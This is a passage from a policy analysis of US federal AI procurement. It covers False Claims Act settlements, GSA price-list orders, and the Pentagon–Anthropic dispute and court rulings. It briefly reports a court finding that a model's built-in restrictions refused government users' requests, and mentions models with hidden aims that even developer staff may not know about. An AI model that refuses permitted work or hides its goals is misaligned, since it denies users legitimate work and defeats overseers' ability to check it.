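| Contractor | Alleged falsehood | Settlement | Time from lawsuit to settlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aerojet Rocketdyne | Misrepresented its compliance with security requirements in defence and NASA contracts | $9 million (July 2022) | Nearly 7 years |
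| MORSECORP | Left its score of 104 in place after learning it was −142 | $4.6 million (March 2025) | About 2 years |
| Georgia Tech's research corporation | Reported a score of 98 for a network that did not exist | $875,000 (September 2025) | About 3 years |

The whistleblowers at Aerojet and Georgia Tech had worked on security at those organizations. Brian Markus, who sued Aerojet, received $2.61 million of the settlement. A contracting officer reading Aerojet's proposals would have had little chance of finding what Markus knew. MORSECORP corrected its score only in June 2023, eleven months after the consultant's warning and three months after the government subpoenaed it.

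The government alleged that Georgia Tech's score of 98 described an imaginary campus-wide system, not the laboratory's actual computers. Georgia Tech settled without admitting liability, so no court decided whether the allegation was true. A similar problem could easily arise with AI if a developer reported excellent test results for a configuration it does not sell.

These amounts may be too small to deter a large AI developer. In the earlier example, exaggerating was worth $6 million to a bidder, so a $9 million penalty would deter it only if the chance of having to pay were at least two in three. The risk of losing customers and future contracts would strengthen the deterrent. Settlements cover only cases that somebody reported, so they don't show how many false claims went unnoticed.

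For AI, the False Claims Act is likely to be most useful where employees know something that the buyer does not. If a developer runs five tests for help with biological weapons and reports only the four that its model passed, the people who ran the fifth will know. An agency can make it easier for them to come forward with a strong case by requiring a signed list of every such test, with dates, model versions and results, which an employee could compare with the company's records. The list would not help with a model's hidden aims, which the developer's own staff may not know about.

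## Whether frontier AI is bought through scored competitions

A safety factor can influence a purchase only if the agency compares proposals, and agencies can buy a frontier model without comparing any. GSA has negotiated discounts with most of the best-known developers, and agencies can order their models at the listed price. The benefits agency could pick a model from GSA's list and order it through a reseller instead of spending months rating Alder, Birch and Cedar.

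### Orders from a price list

GSA calls its discount programme OneGov. The first AI deals under it were almost free. In August 2025, GSA (2025) announced that all three branches of government could have Anthropic's Claude for $1, on terms that MeriTalk compared to those OpenAI had agreed earlier that month. In September, xAI offered its Grok models for 42 cents per agency, which GSA (2025) called the lowest price so far. OpenAI and Anthropic have since moved to charging for use. The prices below come from GSA's *Buy SI*, a web page that the agency updated on 25 November 2026. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", GSA's new name for AI.)

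| Seller | Product | Price | Until |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Enterprise | 40% off tokens | January 2029 |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT Enterprise | 50% off tokens | December 2028 |
| Google | Gemini for Government | $0.47 per agency | February 2027 |
| xAI | Grok for Government Teams | $0.42 per agency | March 2027 |
| Perplexity | Enterprise Pro for Government | $0.25 per agency | March 2027 |

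Tokens are the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes, so a discount on tokens lowers the price of using the model. According to GSA, OpenAI's agreement runs for 27 months from 1 October 2026, with no access fee and no minimum order. Agencies can buy directly, through resellers or through cloud marketplaces. FedScoop's *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (2026) reports that Anthropic's agreement has no minimum either.

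Agencies can place these orders under GSA's Multiple Award Schedule, a long-term contract for buying commercial products from vendors GSA has already approved. GSA doesn't mention comparing developers on published factors in either its price list or its OpenAI announcement. GSA also invites more AI companies to come forward, so it seems to be adding sellers to a catalogue rather than choosing a winner.

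GSA does require cloud services to have authorisation under FedRAMP, the government's security programme for such services, or to be in the process of getting it. The OpenAI agreement also includes GSA's AI contract terms. Developers must meet these conditions, but no developer gets a better place on the list for exceeding them. FedRAMP also concerns the security of the service, which could be very secure even if its model could help somebody culture a pathogen.

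An agency can still ask several schedule vendors for quotes and rate them on safety, but it has to do so before it chooses a model. If it has already chosen Claude and asks three resellers for quotes, all three will offer the same model, and a safety factor could only compare how well the resellers set it up.

The almost-free offers make price unimportant. Until February 2027, an agency choosing between Gemini and Grok would pay five cents more for Gemini, so it has no financial reason to choose the one it thinks is less safe. However, few contracting officers would run a careful evaluation for a purchase of less than a dollar. GSA measures the success of its OneGov AI agreements by savings and access. It estimates that they have saved about $1.4 billion and expanded access to AI tools for roughly 3.5 million federal employees.

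Paying by use has one advantage for safety. An agency with no minimum order can move its spending to another developer next month, so its current developer could lose the business sooner than under a five-year contract. This threat weakens as staff build their work around one product.

### A shared platform, a no-bid contract and a Defense agreement

Agencies can also use GSA's USAi platform, which was free when it launched in August 2025. In September 2026, Will reported that agencies would now pay a platform fee plus usage costs (*USAi is no longer free for federal agencies, website update says*). Ryan Palmer, who leads the design of GSA's AI systems, says GSA handles acquisition and testing so that agencies can "rapidly turn the key" (FedScoop, *What do agencies get now that USAi isn’t free?*, 2026).

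An agency on USAi chooses among models that GSA has already made available, so it doesn't need to collect proposals. For safety to affect that choice, GSA would have to test for it when admitting models or show agencies the results side by side. That could be more efficient than having 40 agencies each write their own safety factor, but it would also concentrate the decision at GSA. On 27 February 2026, GSA told agencies that it was immediately suspending every Anthropic model on the platform.

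The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) shows how a cheap trial can lead to a purchase without competition. In December 2025, it gave all its workers access to Claude under the $1 deal, which was due to end on 31 October 2026. Bruce (2026), in *HHS plans no-bid enterprise AI deal with Anthropic*, reports that HHS intended to award Anthropic a sole-source contract to keep Claude running. Such a contract has only one candidate, so a safety rating could not have changed who won.

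HHS planned to award Anthropic a contract without competition before holding a broader AI competition, according to FedScoop's *HHS to make sole-source award to Anthropic ahead of broader AI competition* (2026). The broader competition would be a good opportunity to rate safety. HHS staff have used Claude at work, so they should know more about its everyday behaviour than they could learn from a proposal. But they know less about its rivals, and evaluators may find it hard to tell whether a model seems safe because it is safe or because they are used to it.

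The Defense Department can buy outside the FAR through agreements called "other transactions". The law encourages competition for these, but the department doesn't have to follow Part 15 or publish weighted evaluation factors. Its July 2025 agreement with Anthropic was one of these, worth up to $200 million over two years according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

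The department still tests each new Claude model before using it. The department and outside cloud providers test the model's security and run prompts that imitate real tasks, then compare the answers with human responses and with a baseline. Anthropic doesn't supervise the work. This resembles the retesting that the benefits agency would want for each new version. But the testing happens after the department has picked a supplier, so it can keep a bad model out of use but doesn't reward a developer for offering a better one.

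The Department of Energy's instruction to include safety criteria applies to solicitations, so it would have little effect when an agency orders from a price list.

### What one customer can get a developer to change

Even in a competition, a safety factor works only if developers want the contract enough to change something. GSA's list has five sellers, which gives an agency some choice. In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other vendors. But he also praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", and a buyer that badly wants one model has less bargaining power than a list of five sellers suggests.

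Developers will adapt a product for a large customer. Since March 2025, the Defense Department has used Claude Gov, a set of models that Anthropic made for national security work. The usage policy for Claude Gov had fewer restrictions than the commercial one and allowed offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. Its monitoring system records risk scores but can't stop a request. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial model, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with the government and its partners to fix this.

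In both cases the customer ended up with fewer restrictions. An agency that wanted more restrictions might also succeed, because blocking a type of request is often no harder than allowing it. Retraining a model to remove a dangerous capability is a much bigger demand. The benefits agency, spending $8 million a year, would probably have to settle for changes to settings, filters and monitoring.

The Defense Department's agreement was worth at most $100 million a year to Anthropic. The government had much more leverage when it threatened the company's other business. Anthropic told the court that a full ban would cut its revenue from defence contractors and other customers connected with the department by 50% to 100%. It estimated the effect on its 2026 revenue at "multiple billions of dollars", or at least 20 times the agreement's maximum annual value. The government did not rebut this evidence.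 An agency running an ordinary competition cannot make such a threat, and the threat did not change Anthropic's position.

### The dispute over permitted uses

In autumn 2025, the Defense Department and Anthropic were discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept two, which prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

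Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough to carry out autonomous warfare, given the possible consequences of a mistake. He also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Anthropic presented its restrictions on both uses as conclusions from its knowledge of how its models fail, and offered to help the department move to another supplier.

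The department mainly argued that the military, not a supplier, should decide how to use its tools within the law. According to WFMD, department spokesman Sean Parnell said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. The two sides therefore seem to have disagreed mainly about who should have the power to rule out these uses, and less about whether the department should pursue them.

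Under Secretary Emil Michael gave further reasons in a four-page memo. He wrote that Anthropic wanted an approval role in operational decisions, that it could disable or alter the model during a war, and that its leadership had questioned the use of its technology during active operations. He later explained that the "approval role" referred to a meeting at which Anthropic said the department would have to call it in real time for an exception to a restriction. An official with minutes to act could reasonably object to that requirement. Anthropic had confirmed to the department that it did not object to the use of its tools in the operation in question.

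On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then directed the department to designate the company a supply chain risk and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with it, even on work unrelated to defence. On 4 March, a day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to agreeing on contract language.

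Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two different laws.

| | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington, DC |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026 |
| Law behind the designation | A defence procurement law on sabotage by adversaries | A 2018 law on supply chain security |
| Result | Struck down the designation and the wider ban | Upheld the designation, 2–1 |
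| Main reason | The government was punishing Anthropic for its public criticism | The department had "ample support" for finding a security risk |
| What happened next | The government said it would appeal | Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that Anthropic could not see, change or switch off a model once the department had deployed it. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, and by then was arguing that Anthropic might sabotage a future update. Lin found nothing to support this and noted that agencies were still discussing joint work with the company on Mythos, then its newest model.

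The appeals court put more weight on what Claude had refused to do. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the majority found restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The majority also found that the department acted because Anthropic refused a contract term the department considered essential, not because of the company's views on regulation. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the May hearing, she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

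Lin's finding that Anthropic can't control a deployed model is compatible with the appeals court's point about refusals, because the developer's training can still cause a model to refuse requests after the developer has lost access to it.

Anthropic petitioned for a rehearing on 13 October, and the court had not ruled on it by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Defense Department and its contractors can't use Claude in defence work, but civilian agencies can buy it at GSA's 40% discount. HHS announced after the President's order that it would disable Claude, but less than eight months later it was planning a no-bid contract for it.

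### When a buyer counts a restriction as a weakness

The department could have avoided much of this litigation by choosing another supplier. Lin noted that nobody disputed its right to do so. Hegseth had already ordered in January that every department contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" term. In a Part 15 competition, that term could be a pass/fail requirement, and a developer that insisted on Anthropic's two restrictions would fail it. At another agency, the same restrictions might earn a higher safety rating.

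An agency that scores safety should specify in its request for proposals which refusals it wants. A benefits agency, for example, might give credit to a model that refuses to disclose another applicant's records and mark down one that refuses to discuss a bereavement. If the agency asks only for "strong safeguards", bidders can't tell whether an extra restriction will raise or lower their score, and they may not mention it.

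Restrictions on use also reverse the problem of verification. The developer has to check whether the agency is keeping a promise, such as not using the model for mass surveillance, rather than the agency checking the developer's claim that its model resists attacks. Anthropic can't see the department's prompts, so it would have had to take the department's word, much as an agency does when it relies on an unaudited safety plan.

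The dispute does provide some evidence that Anthropic is sincere, because a developer that risks billions of dollars over a restriction probably means to keep it. A paragraph about responsible use in a proposal is weaker evidence, since a careless developer can easily copy one. However, Anthropic may have expected its stand to win it other customers, and a company can be sincere about two prohibited uses without its model being safe in other respects.

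Other developers may conclude from the ruling that a restriction could lose them much more than one contract. If so, some will drop restrictions that they privately think are sensible. Anthropic argues that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the department's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. CCIA, an industry association, also thinks the ruling leaves contractors less certain about what counts as a supply chain risk (*D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities*, 2026).

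The reasoning about black boxes could also apply well beyond Anthropic. At the May hearing, two judges worried that the government can't predict what Claude will do, which is true of every frontier model. A buyer that can't check a model has to rely partly on its trust in the seller, and officials may lose that trust because of a company's safety record or its politics. One advantage of a scored competition over an order from the top is that published factors and written reasons make it harder to pass off a political objection as a safety judgment.

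### Legislation as the alternative

Some people would rather put safety duties in a law that covers every developer. The Anthropic dispute strengthens their case, because it shows that a government customer may want fewer restrictions than the developer does. A customer may also have little reason to pay for safeguards, such as those against biological weapons, that mostly protect other people. Purchasing rules don't bind developers that sell nothing to the government, and those that do sell to it may follow the rules only for the government's version. A law could apply the same duties to every version and keep rivals from undercutting careful developers by skipping safety work.

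According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), members of Congress had put forward three major AI proposals by 4 December 2026, none of which had become law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, while Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies.

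Supporters of purchasing rules can reply that these rules take effect sooner than legislation. GSA's AI clause took effect about seven months after its first draft. If Congress passes the SAFE AI Act, most of its measures would start 18 months later.

But an administration can also withdraw purchasing rules quickly, as it did with the software attestation requirement and the outside cybersecurity certificates. A statute is harder to undo, and a developer deciding whether to hire a permanent safety team may care more about what the rules will be in five years than what they are now.

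Legislation could also make scored competitions work better. A contracting officer can't send inspectors into a developer's offices for six months, but evaluators working under a law like the SAFE AI Act could already be there. If the law let them share their findings with agencies, the benefits agency could learn whether Birch follows its release rules without paying for an audit or taking Birch's word.
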